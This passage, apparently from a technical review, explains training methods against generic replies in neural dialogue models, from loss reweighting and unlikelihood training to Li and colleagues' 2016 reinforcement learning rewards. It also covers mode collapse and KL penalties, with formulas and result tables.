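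The filter was less reliable on noisier data. On film scripts, it raised distinct-2 from 0.001 to at most 0.008, while human replies scored 0.31. On 220,000 Twitter exchanges, deleting generic replies lowered distinct-2 from 0.0062 to 0.0046. The average output grew from 20.6 to 29.0 words, about twice the human length, so short replies were not that model's problem. Nobody rated the outputs, and the paper has no count of stock phrases.

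Deleting replies changes what the model learns because the model is trained to match how often each human reply appears in the data. Without "I don't know" in the names example, a perfect model would always return a name, even for a speaker who really did not know.

### Counting common replies for less

A gentler method keeps every reply but reduces the influence of the dull ones. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, argued that likelihood training gives a generic reply as much emphasis as a specific one, so phrases that recur throughout the data come to dominate the loss. They multiplied the loss for each reply by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is proportional to

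$$\Phi(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.33\,f(Y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.33\,\left||Y|-L\right|}$$

where *f*(*Y*) is the number of times beyond three that the reply occurs in the data, |*Y*| is its length in tokens and *L* is the average length of a reply. They then divide by the highest value among the replies to the same message, so that the best reply always has a weight of 1.

One message in their data remarks that being single is pretty good. The reply "I think so", which occurs 30 times in the data, has a weight of 0.149. A ten-token reply from someone who has been single for 23 years and does not recommend it has a weight of 1. (The printed weights do not quite follow from the printed formula, but the order does.)

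The effect on a perfectly trained model is easy to derive. If *p* is the distribution of human replies and *w* is the weight, the weighted loss is lowest when the model's distribution is

$$q(Y|X) = \frac{w(Y|X)\,p(Y|X)}{\sum_{Y'} w(Y'|X)\,p(Y'|X)}$$

Suppose that, in the example of the names, "I don't know" has a weight of 0.15 and every name has a weight of 1. The dull reply's share falls from 2% to 0.3%, while each name keeps about 1%. Any weight below one half for the dull reply makes a name the most likely reply, and a weight of zero is the same as deleting the dull reply. So reweighting openly trains the model towards something other than human conversation.

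Liu and colleagues trained on 7 million pairs from Chinese social media. Three people rated the replies to 500 new messages, and a reply counted as acceptable if it was readable and relevant, even if generic. The researchers also generated replies to another 100,000 messages and counted how often seven stock phrases appeared. The last column gives the total for all seven.

| Method | Acceptable | Relevant and interesting | Stock replies per 100,000 |
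|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 42% | 10.6% | 8,605 |
| MMI re-ranking | 41% | 4.4% | 19,126 |
| Beam search with a rank penalty | 49% | 11.7% | 4,327 |
| Reweighted training | 55% | 18.1% | 1,862 |

This is the direct count of generic replies that the original work on MMI lacked, and MMI does badly on it. Most of MMI's total comes from "I want to know, too", which it produced 13,764 times, compared with 3,211 for the ordinary model. The reverse model may have scored that reply highly because it indicates that the message was probably a question.

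Reweighting cut occurrences of the seven phrases by over three quarters, but because the list was fixed in advance, it is unclear whether other stock phrases took their place. Distinct-2 rose only from 0.307 to 0.359. When asked to recommend some good books, the reweighted model named *Dream of the Red Chamber*, while the ordinary model replied that it depended on what kind of books the user liked.

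Weighting by length alone raised acceptance to 51%, while weighting by frequency alone left it at 42%. Liu and colleagues attribute the frequency result to how rarely replies repeated, with only about 0.5% occurring more than three times. Acceptance is also a poor test of frequency weighting, because replacing a generic reply with a specific one may not affect whether it is accepted, and they don't report how many stock phrases that version produced. Keeping one randomly chosen reply per message also left acceptance at 42%. This should have helped if the main problem were having many replies to the same message, though replies to similar messages still compete.

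### Ranking the true reply above a random one

Wu and colleagues wanted the message to have more influence on which words a model picks. They paired each message *X* and true reply *Y* with a reply drawn at random from the data, and added a ranking term to the loss. If the model makes the true reply *r* times as probable as the random one, the loss is

$$-\log p(Y|X) + \lambda \max(0,\ \gamma - \log r)$$

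With their setting of γ = 0.18, the extra term is zero once the true reply is about 1.2 times as probable as the random one. Most random replies are specific to some other conversation and are so improbable here that the term is zero. But the model in our example gives "I don't know" twice the probability of "Robert" as a reply to a question about names, so when "I don't know" is drawn as the random reply, the term lowers its probability. The term therefore mainly penalises replies that are probable in conversations where they do not belong.

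They trained on their Douban data with λ = 0.1 and four random replies per pair, which doubled the training time from seven days to fourteen. Three people then labelled ten replies to each of 100 messages.

| Model | Irrelevant or garbled | Usable, including generic | Informative | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 0.285 | 110.0 |
| Likelihood, MMI | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% | 0.312 | 110.0 |
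| Latent variable | 50.8% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 0.329 | 96.9 |
| Ranking term | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% | 0.358 | 85.6 |
| Ranking term, MMI | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% | 0.345 | 85.6 |

The fall in perplexity is the most interesting result, because a term that only pulled a well-trained model away from human frequencies would have raised perplexity. The ordinary model had probably not learned all it could from its data, and the ranking term helped it use the message. However, both models made seven passes through the data, which also gave the ranking model twice the computing time.

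Wu and colleagues conclude that the fundamental fault lies in learning, not in the search, because MMI helped much less than the ranking term. But the ranking term's success does not show that the model had learned wrongly, since a change to training can move a dull reply off the top of even a perfect model's list.

The latent-variable model in the table receives a random list of numbers along with the message, and training encourages different numbers to go with different replies. If the numbers came to represent the missing facts about a speaker, each draw could make a different name the most likely reply without changing the overall frequencies. In this experiment, variety increased more than informative replies did, which rose by only three points.

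### Penalising overused words

Welleck and colleagues' remedy for repetition, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of chosen tokens directly. For a set *C* of unwanted tokens, Welleck and colleagues add the loss

$$-\sum_{c \in C}\log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

which is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. In one version, the unwanted tokens are words that have already occurred in the text, except for the correct next word. In another, the model writes a continuation of its own, and the loss penalises every token in a repeated phrase. That second stage took only 1,500 training updates.

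With both versions together, beam search produced 19,100 different words on Wikipedia text, up from 9,500 and close to the 19,800 in human text. Crowdworkers chose this model's continuations over the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, crowdworkers chose this model's continuations 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers chose them 83% of the time in the same comparison.

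Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to conversation. To stop a model from overusing common words, they tracked how often each word appeared in its recent output and multiplied the penalty on that word by

$$p_{\text{model}}\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{human}}}$$

A word that makes up 6% of the model's output and 4% of human text has a multiplier of 0.024. If a word is a thousand times rarer but overused in the same proportion, its multiplier is a thousand times smaller, so the penalty falls mostly on very common words.

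The model was a transformer trained on 2.2 billion Reddit examples and then on a version of Persona-Chat. The vocabulary was divided into four classes, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human text. F1 measures word overlap with the human reply, and α is the strength of the penalty.

| Output | Perplexity | F1 | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
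| Likelihood | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Likelihood, nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.5 | 11.4 | 0.160 | 42.5% | 32.2% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood, sampling from all tokens | 11.4 | 0.141 | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% |

In the last row, where replies were sampled from the ordinary model without restriction, all four classes came within a percentage point of the human figures. The model had learned these frequencies correctly from likelihood training, and the search for likely replies caused the overuse of common words. These are counts of words, not of generic replies, but they come from a dialogue model and favour the view that the search, rather than training, makes replies dull.

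Unlikelihood training therefore distorted the model's distribution, rather than correcting a mistake in these frequencies, until the search produced roughly the right share of common words. Perplexity rose as a result. At the strongest setting, a human reply of five tokens became about a third as probable as before. Li, Roller and colleagues call the rise in perplexity small. At a similar share of frequent words, the model trained with α = 100 had a higher F1 than nucleus sampling, although F1 tends to favour likely replies. Judges who compared whole conversations also significantly preferred a model trained this way to the ordinary one as a partner for a long conversation.

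The penalty depends only on how often a word occurs across all the output, not on whether it suits the message. A model could satisfy it by mentioning kayaks as often as people do, even in replies to messages that have nothing to do with them. Penalising one fault can also make another worse. In the same paper's tests on conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising phrases copied from the context cut copying from 44.1% to 22.9% of phrases under greedy search, but repetition within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both reduced copying to 31.3% and repetition to 0.9%.

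Researchers can also apply the loss to whole replies that people have labelled as bad. When Li, Roller and colleagues applied it to contradictions, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. They note that He and Glass had used a related method, negative training, against generic replies.

### Setting the level of detail

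*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes models with settings that can be changed after training to make replies more or less specific. It measures specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If *R* is the number of replies in the data and *c* is the number that contain a given word, the word's score is log(*R*/*c*), rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In their first method, conditional training, they sorted the training replies into ten equal groups by average word rarity and gave the network the group number at every step of writing. After training, a user can request a group. In the names example, "I don't know" consists of common words, so it would fall into a lower group than the names. If the user requested a more specific reply, the model would choose only among the names, even though it had learned how often people give each reply within a group.

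The second method, weighted decoding, leaves training alone and adds a bonus to each word's score during the search:

$$\log p(y_k \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}) + w\,f(y_k)$$

Here *f* is the measured feature, such as rarity, and *w* is its weight. This only shifts the output towards the feature, and a large weight favours the feature even when the words don't fit. When a user mentioned studying law, the ordinary model replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 added a question about how long the user had been studying. A weight of 7 produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 produced a jumble of several languages. Conditional training covered a narrower range, but its replies stayed sensible. At a high setting, it produced the still generic "That sounds like a rewarding career!"

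Neither method worked well for every feature. Conditional training could not control repetition, because people rarely repeat themselves, so there were too few examples to learn from. It also learned only a weak link between its setting and how closely a reply related to the message. Weighted decoding could control both features but was clumsier with questions. Favouring question words could produce "What???????", while discouraging them also blocked harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit". With conditional training, See and colleagues could set the share of turns in a conversation that should contain questions, for example 70%, and leave the timing to the model.

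See and colleagues tested these settings in full conversations with people. Controlling repetition, specificity and questions together made the model significantly more engaging than the ordinary one. It matched the winner of a 2018 competition on the same task, which had trained on much more data but had no such controls. They conclude that ordinary models fail to balance specific talk with generic talk, and questions with other kinds of turn. They do not treat more specificity or more questions as always better, since asking too many questions can seem nosy and asking too few can seem self-centred.

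### Training on mutual information

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that earlier work had conflated two problems, uninformative replies and a lack of diversity. A model that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse but uninformative, while one that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz" may be relevant but is not diverse. Their method, Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM), has a separate term for each problem.

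One way to make replies more varied is to train a second network, the discriminator, to tell human replies from generated ones by how well each matches the message. The dialogue model is trained to make the difference in how well they match as small as possible. It also receives random numbers as input, so it can give different replies to the same message. If the training succeeded completely, its replies would be as varied as people's.

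For informativeness, they bring mutual information into training. They use a backward model *q*, which estimates the message from the reply, and the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \geq H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(X|Y)\right]$$

The entropy of the messages, *H*(*X*), is fixed, so raising the backward model's average score raises a lower limit on the mutual information. With 1,000 equally likely messages, *H*(*X*) is 6.9 in natural logarithms. If the backward model gives the right message a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is zero. If the replies become specific enough to raise that probability to 1 in 10, the limit rises to 4.6.

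To train on this term, the researchers sample a reply, score it with the backward model, and make the reply more probable if its score is above average and less probable if it is below. This is a policy gradient with the backward score as the reward, so AIM could be classed as either a changed loss or reinforcement learning. A further version, DAIM, trains the backward model in the same way, because that model can also become bland and predict the same message from many replies.

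| Method | Reddit BLEU | Reddit distinct-2 | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.153 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
| MMI re-ranking | 1.87 | 0.127 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Discriminator only | 1.83 | 0.199 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.205 | 0.85 | 0.092 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.220 | 0.81 | 0.137 |

The results support the distinction between the two problems. The discriminator alone made the output more varied but slightly lowered BLEU, and adding mutual information raised BLEU on both datasets. But human replies on Reddit had a distinct-2 of 0.616, so even DAIM's replies were much less varied than human ones.

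A reply can also score well on information without making much sense. When a user asked "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the ordinary model answered "I don't know." and AIM answered "Though he didn't use a potato."

Seven judges compared the systems on each of 600 Reddit messages. They found DAIM more informative than the ordinary model in 53.2% of comparisons and more relevant in 52.5%. Against MMI, the figures were 51.6% and 49.7%. Human replies beat DAIM on informativeness in 61.5% of comparisons. DAIM took about 3.5 times as much computing time as ordinary training, which is a lot for such a small preference.

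## How did the first reward against dull replies work, and what did it improve?

In 2016, two years before AIM, Li, Monroe and colleagues trained a dialogue model on a reward for keeping a conversation going (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*). Three of the six researchers had also worked on MMI decoding. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* calls their work the first attempt to use reinforcement learning in a conversational system where one network produces the whole reply.

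Reinforcement learning was already common in dialogue systems built for tasks such as booking. Those systems chose from a limited set of actions or filled in hand-built templates, and their designers could reward them for completing the task. Open conversation has no such test of success, so Li and colleagues had to define what makes a conversation good.

### A dull reply as a bad move

Li and colleagues wanted a chatbot whose replies were interesting, varied and informative enough to keep a person talking, and they doubted that predicting the next line was a good stand-in for that goal. They gave the usual explanation for dull replies, but added the objection that "I don't know" is a bad action because it closes the conversation down. They drew a comparison with the "yes, and" rule of improvised comedy, in which performers accept what a partner says and add to it.

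In one example from Li and colleagues, a model talks to itself. After "How old are you?", "I'm 16." and "16?", it produces "I don't know what you are talking about", and the conversation never recovers. Li and colleagues attribute this to that last reply, which offers no way to continue. Likelihood training scores each line only by comparison with the human one, so it cannot account for what follows. But the model in the example already used MMI re-ranking, which also scores one reply at a time, so the example is equally evidence against MMI.

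A model that imitated people perfectly would keep conversations going as often as people do, provided its replies were sampled. A reward is easier to justify when the model is imperfect, when the decoder searches for the most likely reply, or when designers want something other than typical human behaviour. Film characters, for example, often end conversations on purpose.

### How policy gradient learns from a score

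In reinforcement learning, a policy determines how likely each action is in a given situation, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. For Li and colleagues, the situation is the last two turns of the conversation, written *X* below, and an action is a complete reply, *Y*. The policy is the network's probability distribution over replies. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

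$$J = \sum_{Y} p(Y|X)\,r(X,Y)$$

which is the average reward of replies sampled from the model.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible replies is unlimited. Policy gradient estimates how to increase it from a few samples. The method relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability, written ∇ and giving the direction in which to adjust the network's weights, equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

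$$\nabla J = \sum_{Y} p(Y|X)\,r(X,Y)\,\nabla\log p(Y|X) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(X,Y)\,\nabla\log p(Y|X)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own replies, so a handful of samples gives an estimate of it.

Likelihood training also adjusts the weights along ∇log *p*(*Y*|*X*), but only for the human reply. Policy gradient makes the same adjustment for replies the model generates, in proportion to their rewards. The policy gradient formula doesn't include the human reply, so training can favour replies that don't appear in the data.

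Estimates from a few samples are noisy. Suppose a model gives a dull reply 80% of the time and a specific one 20% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 2. Because both rewards are positive, training makes the dull reply slightly more probable each time the model samples it, which happens in four updates out of five. The dull reply still becomes less probable on average, because samples of the specific reply have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

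Subtracting a baseline from every reward reduces this noise. If the baseline is 1.2, the average reward in the example, the dull reply scores −0.2 and the specific one 0.8. Sampling either reply then makes the dull one less probable. *Teaching Machines to Converse* shows that the baseline does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all replies always add up to one. The baseline can be the mean of past rewards or, as in Li and colleagues' mutual information training, an estimate from another network.

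They preferred policy gradient to Q-learning because policy gradient could start from a likelihood model that already gave plausible replies. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action, and those estimates can differ from a likelihood model's scores by orders of magnitude.

### From subtitles to simulated conversations

Li and colleagues first trained a sequence-to-sequence model with attention by maximum likelihood, on about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles. In each pair, the input was two consecutive sentences and the target was the sentence that followed. They compared this first stage to the training of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that also began with supervised training.

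The researchers did not want to start the conversations from this model because its dull replies would give reinforcement learning too little variety. If 90% of a model's replies were dull, all five candidates for a message would be dull 59% of the time, leaving training with only dull replies to choose from. The researchers report that samples from such models were often dull, but Serban and colleagues had found the opposite, so it is unclear how much this problem affected sampled candidates.

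The researchers therefore trained the model on a mutual information reward, an approach that earlier work on MMI had avoided as too difficult. The model sampled replies to each message, and fixed forward and reverse models scored them. At first, the researchers used the likelihood loss for the opening tokens of each reply and the reward for the rest. They gradually shortened the likelihood part until the reward covered the whole reply.

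Finally, the model practised in simulated conversations between two agents. The first agent replied to a message from the training data, the second answered that reply, and they continued taking turns. The simulations began with two turns and grew to at most five, with five candidate replies at each step. Following every candidate through five turns would produce 3,125 conversations, and Li and colleagues gave this growth as their reason for stopping at five. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, two of whose authors took part in the work, describes the second agent as a standard sequence-to-sequence model standing in for a human user. It adds that each update used a single sampled conversation.

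The update multiplies the gradient for each turn by the total reward of the conversation, so a reply also gets credit for what follows it. If "I'll come with you" tends to lead to good exchanges, it becomes more probable even if its own reward is ordinary. But this way of assigning credit is crude, because a dull turn in an otherwise good conversation also becomes more probable. Such mistakes average out only over many conversations.

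Li and colleagues also filtered the opening messages. They considered "why?" a bad opening because it is unclear how the conversation could proceed. From 10 million subtitle messages, they kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

### A reward for turns that are easy to answer

The reward for each turn is a weighted sum of three scores:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

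The first score, *r*₁, measures ease of answering. Li and colleagues wrote a list *S* of eight dull replies, including "I have no idea", and used the fixed likelihood model to estimate how probable each would be as an answer to the turn *a*:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s|a)$$

Here *N*ₛ is the number of tokens in the dull reply *s*. If the dull replies to a turn have an average log-probability of −1 per token (a probability of about 37%), the turn's reward is 1. If the average is −3 (about 5%), the reward is 3. After weighting, the second turn's reward is 0.5 higher.

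This score penalises turns that are likely to draw a dull answer, whether or not the turns themselves are dull. "I don't know" scores low only if people tend to answer it with another dull line. A generic turn can score well if it is easy to answer, while a specific question that few people could answer scores badly.

The score also depends on a model known to overrate dull replies. After "How old are you?", the earlier subtitle model assigned "I don't know." a log-probability of −0.79 per token. If the scoring model in these experiments behaved similarly, and the other seven phrases scored about the same, asking someone's age would earn a reward of only 0.79. That low reward would mark the question as hard to answer, although almost everyone can answer it.

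Averaging logarithms can also give a higher reward to a turn that is more likely to get a dull answer. Suppose that after one turn, one of the eight dull phrases has a log-probability of −1 per token and the other seven have −5. The reward is 4.5. If all eight phrases have −4 after another turn, the reward is only 4. With four tokens per phrase, the most likely dull answer to the first turn has a probability of 1.8%, while each dull answer to the second has a probability of about one in nine million. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes the reward more simply, as minus the probability of a dull response, which would rank these two turns correctly.

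Eight phrases do not cover every dull reply. Li and colleagues expected that making these phrases less likely would also make other dull replies less likely, because the network represents similar replies by similar lists of numbers. They did not test this.

### Rewards for new information and coherence

The second score, *r*₂, measures information flow. It penalises an agent for repeating its own previous turn, which Li and colleagues hoped would keep the conversation moving. The network represents each turn as a list of numbers, *h*, and the score compares the lists for two consecutive turns by the same agent:

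$$r_2 = -\log\cos(h_{\text{previous}}, h_{\text{current}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an exact repetition scores 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3. The score grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero and is undefined when the cosine is negative.

*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* gives a different version of the information flow reward, in which a sigmoid function first converts the cosine into a number between 0 and 1. An exact repetition then receives a reward of 0.31 and a turn with a cosine of zero receives 0.69, a difference of less than 0.1 after weighting. Information flow would then have mattered much less than ease of answering. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

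The third score, *r*₃, measures coherence. Li and colleagues worried that a turn could earn high rewards while being ungrammatical or unrelated to the conversation, so they gave half the total weight to the mutual information score from the previous stage of training. If *q* is the other agent's last turn, *X* the last two turns and *N* a length in tokens, the score, with its second term from the reverse model, is

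$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a|X) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{backward}}(q|a)$$

According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, the coherence reward balances the other two, which alone would favour conversations that changed the subject too often for users to follow.

The first term of *r*₃ is the old likelihood, averaged over tokens. Li and colleagues had argued that likelihood was a poor stand-in for their goal, but they kept it in the reward, probably because it was the best measure they had of whether a reply made sense. This term still favours dull replies. With the earlier subtitle model's scores, and at half weight, it scores "I don't know." 0.32 higher than "My name is Robert." The backward term and the other rewards must make up this difference for the second reply to win.

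The weights also determine how much coherence a turn can lose without lowering its total reward. A gain of 2 in ease of answering adds 0.5 to the total, which offsets a loss of 1 in coherence. A turn with that gain can therefore be about a third as probable per token and still receive the same total reward. Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights, and they never tested the three rewards separately.

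### Why expected reward favours a single reply

Even with a well-chosen reward, a model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the reply with the highest reward. The expected reward is an average over the model's replies, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best one. This matters for generic replies because maximizing the expected reward does not require varied replies.

Suppose that after "What is your name?" each of the 98 names in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Giving the names equally often earns an average of 1, but so does always answering "Robert". If "Robert" earns 1.001, always answering "Robert" becomes the single best policy. Likelihood training, by contrast, reaches its optimum when the model gives each name as often as people do.

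Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output. But they concede that when the output depends on an input, as in translation, one may care only about the best output for each input.

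Conversation is partly like this, since a user hears only one reply at a time. A dialogue model can give the best reply to each message and still be varied, if different messages have different best replies. The reward therefore has to depend on the message. Otherwise, the best policy would be to give the same new reply to every message.

Ease of answering depends only on the turn itself. A model trained on it alone would score highest by always producing the sentence least likely to draw one of the eight dull answers. Information flow depends on what the agent said before, so it would make the agent vary its turns without relating them to the other agent's. Only the coherence score connects a reply to the message it answers, so the variety in replies to different messages must have come mainly from that score.

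In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) criticised Li and colleagues for using likelihood training only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. They warned that this does not encourage diversity and is risky when the reward is imperfect. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the coherence score still contained the fixed likelihood model. But Jaques and colleagues also showed that adding the old model's log-probability to the reward does not prevent collapse. In the names example, the reward would then be 1 + log 0.01, or −3.61, for each name and log 0.02, or −3.91, for "I don't know". The names would tie, and if one were slightly more common than the rest, always giving that name would maximise the reward.

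To keep variety, Jaques and colleagues also rewarded the new model for spreading out its probability. Together, the two terms penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one, and Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is then

$$\pi(Y) \propto \pi_0(Y)\,e^{r(Y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the old model and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, "I don't know" falls from 2% to about 0.7%, while each name keeps about 1%. Li and colleagues had no such penalty.

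Recent work suggests that training moves towards a single reply well before it reaches the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes when training follows the exact gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two good replies have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1, and a bad reply has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.8. Both good replies then have *a* = 0.2, but the logarithm of the ratio of the first one's probability to the second's grows at a rate of 0.04. The more common reply therefore gains probability relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

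Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal. Their equation supports the claim when equally good replies compete with worse ones. But if every possible reply had the same reward, *a* would be zero and the exact update would change nothing. In their test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, ordinary training put most of the probability on one region. Dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome let the model find all the good regions.

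A Kullback–Leibler penalty helps preserve variety in a model's outputs but does not always solve the problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declined continuously without the penalty. With it, the model kept some variety but had lower training accuracy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that when the penalty is weak and the correct answers earn equal rewards, the output distribution that training aims for may itself be concentrated on few outputs.

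Li and colleagues' model probably never came close to its optimum, because it sampled so few replies. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand would appear among five candidates only about once in 200 attempts. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that with so few samples, policy gradient at first mainly raises the probability of outputs that were already likely, even if less likely ones are better. The initial model, trained on mutual information, may therefore have influenced the results as much as the rewards did.

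### Longer simulated conversations

Li and colleagues tested the model by having it talk to itself, starting from 1,000 opening messages. They counted the turns until one side gave a dull reply or nearly repeated its own previous turn, up to a maximum of seven. For the other measures, they generated a single reply to each message using beam search with a beam size of 10.

| Model | Simulated turns | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
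|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| MMI re-ranking | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

Compared with MMI, reinforcement learning made conversations about a third longer and raised distinct-2 by about a third. MMI had already doubled distinct-2 relative to likelihood, so more than half of the total gain in variety came from MMI.

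The rise in distinct-2 does not rule out collapse. Distinct-2 measures variety across replies to different messages, whereas the mathematical argument concerns how many different replies the model would give to the same message. A model's replies could vary more from message to message even as it gives fewer different replies to each one. Li and colleagues did not measure how much replies to the same message varied.

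Conversation length is a weaker result than it seems, because the stopping rules closely resemble the rewards. One rule ended a conversation when a reply matched any of eight dull phrases. The ease-of-answering reward also used eight phrases, and both were meant to catch replies such as "I don't know what you are talking about". The other rule ended a conversation when two consecutive turns by one agent shared more than 80% of their words, which is close to what the information flow reward penalised. Training on these rewards should therefore lengthen conversations by this measure even if their quality does not change. A model that had switched to "I haven't a clue" could also have continued without triggering the first rule if that phrase was not on the list.

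Li and colleagues acknowledged that phrase matching would make some mistakes but said it worked well in practice. They also chose opening messages for the simulations that were unlikely to draw one of the dull phrases, so conversations that began with ordinary subtitle lines might have ended sooner.

The samples suggest that the rewards delayed dull replies more than they eliminated them. In the conversation that begins "How old are you?", the MMI model produced "I don't know what you are talking about" in the fourth turn. The new model's reply was a question about why the other agent wanted to know, and two more relevant lines followed before the same phrase appeared in the fifth turn. In another sample conversation, the phrase appeared in the seventh turn. Li and colleagues write that the new model lasts longer before it falls into "conversational black holes".

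BLEU fell from 1.44 to 1.28 but stayed above the likelihood model's 1.17. Li and colleagues, who report these scores only in a footnote, expected the drop because they had trained the model to maximize future reward, not to predict the human reply. The differences are weak evidence either way, because the scores are so low and each message had only one human reply for comparison.

The comparison also leaves the source of the gains unclear. The MMI model in the variety test used mutual information only to re-rank replies from the likelihood model, whereas reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on mutual information. Li and colleagues do not report scores for that starting model, so some of the gain over MMI may come from this earlier training rather than from simulated conversations or the two new rewards.

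Research on translation shows why such controls matter. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes an earlier finding that giving every output a reward of 1 could improve BLEU about as much as a meaningful reward. In its own experiments, however, a constant reward added only 0.09 BLEU. The later result supports the view that a model can learn something useful from rewards, but Li and colleagues did not run a comparable test for dialogue.

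### What human judges noticed

Crowdworkers compared the new model with the MMI model in three ways. They judged single replies to 500 messages for general quality and, in a separate task, for how easy the replies were to answer. They also read 200 simulated five-turn conversations and chose the better one in each comparison. Three judges assessed each item.

| Comparison with MMI | Wins | Losses | Ties |
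|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Li and colleagues report no significant improvement in the quality of single replies. They were not surprised, because they had trained the model for the long-term success of a conversation. The result still matters because people usually notice generic responses in single replies. If the rewards had made those replies much more informative, judges would probably have preferred them more often.

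The samples are mixed in this respect. When asked "Do you have any feelings for me?", the MMI model answered "I don't know what you are talking about" and the new model answered "I don't want to hurt your feelings", which is clearly better. After "Shall we get started?", the MMI model replied "Of course!" and the new model replied "Yes. We've got a lot of work to do here." But after "I don't want to go home tonight", the MMI model replied "Really?" and the new model replied "Why?". Both would fit thousands of other statements, though the second is easier to answer, which the reward was designed to encourage.

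The gain in ease of answering is larger, but the judges measured almost exactly what the first reward targeted. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse*, the instructions asked which reply was easier to respond to and promised bonuses to workers whose answers to the same task agreed. This may have encouraged them to rely on obvious cues, such as a question mark. Still, people agreed with the outcome more often than not, which suggests that the likelihood model's estimates of dull answers were useful despite their flaws.

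The strongest evidence for the method is that judges comparing whole conversations preferred its conversations by six to one. They were assessing general quality, so their choice did not depend on the list of dull phrases or the word-overlap rule. The MMI model's conversations often deteriorated after a few turns, and delaying that was a real improvement. But without separate tests of the rewards, there is no way to tell how much of the preference came from fewer dull replies and how much from less repetition.

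The judges only read conversations between two machines. The model had practised with a partner much like its test partner, so it might have done worse with people, who can say anything. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) calls live conversation a more ambitious test than the usual evaluation of such models in their training environment. In its experiments, 100 crowdworkers chatted freely with the models for at least three turns and as long as they liked after that. Length then reflected how long a person wanted to talk, whereas in Li and colleagues' test it reflected how long the model avoided certain phrases and repetitions. The 2019 study also compared its reward functions in a separate experiment.

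Even with these rewards, Li and colleagues found that conversations could go in circles and that the model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, which they saw as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. The fundamental problem, they wrote, was that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

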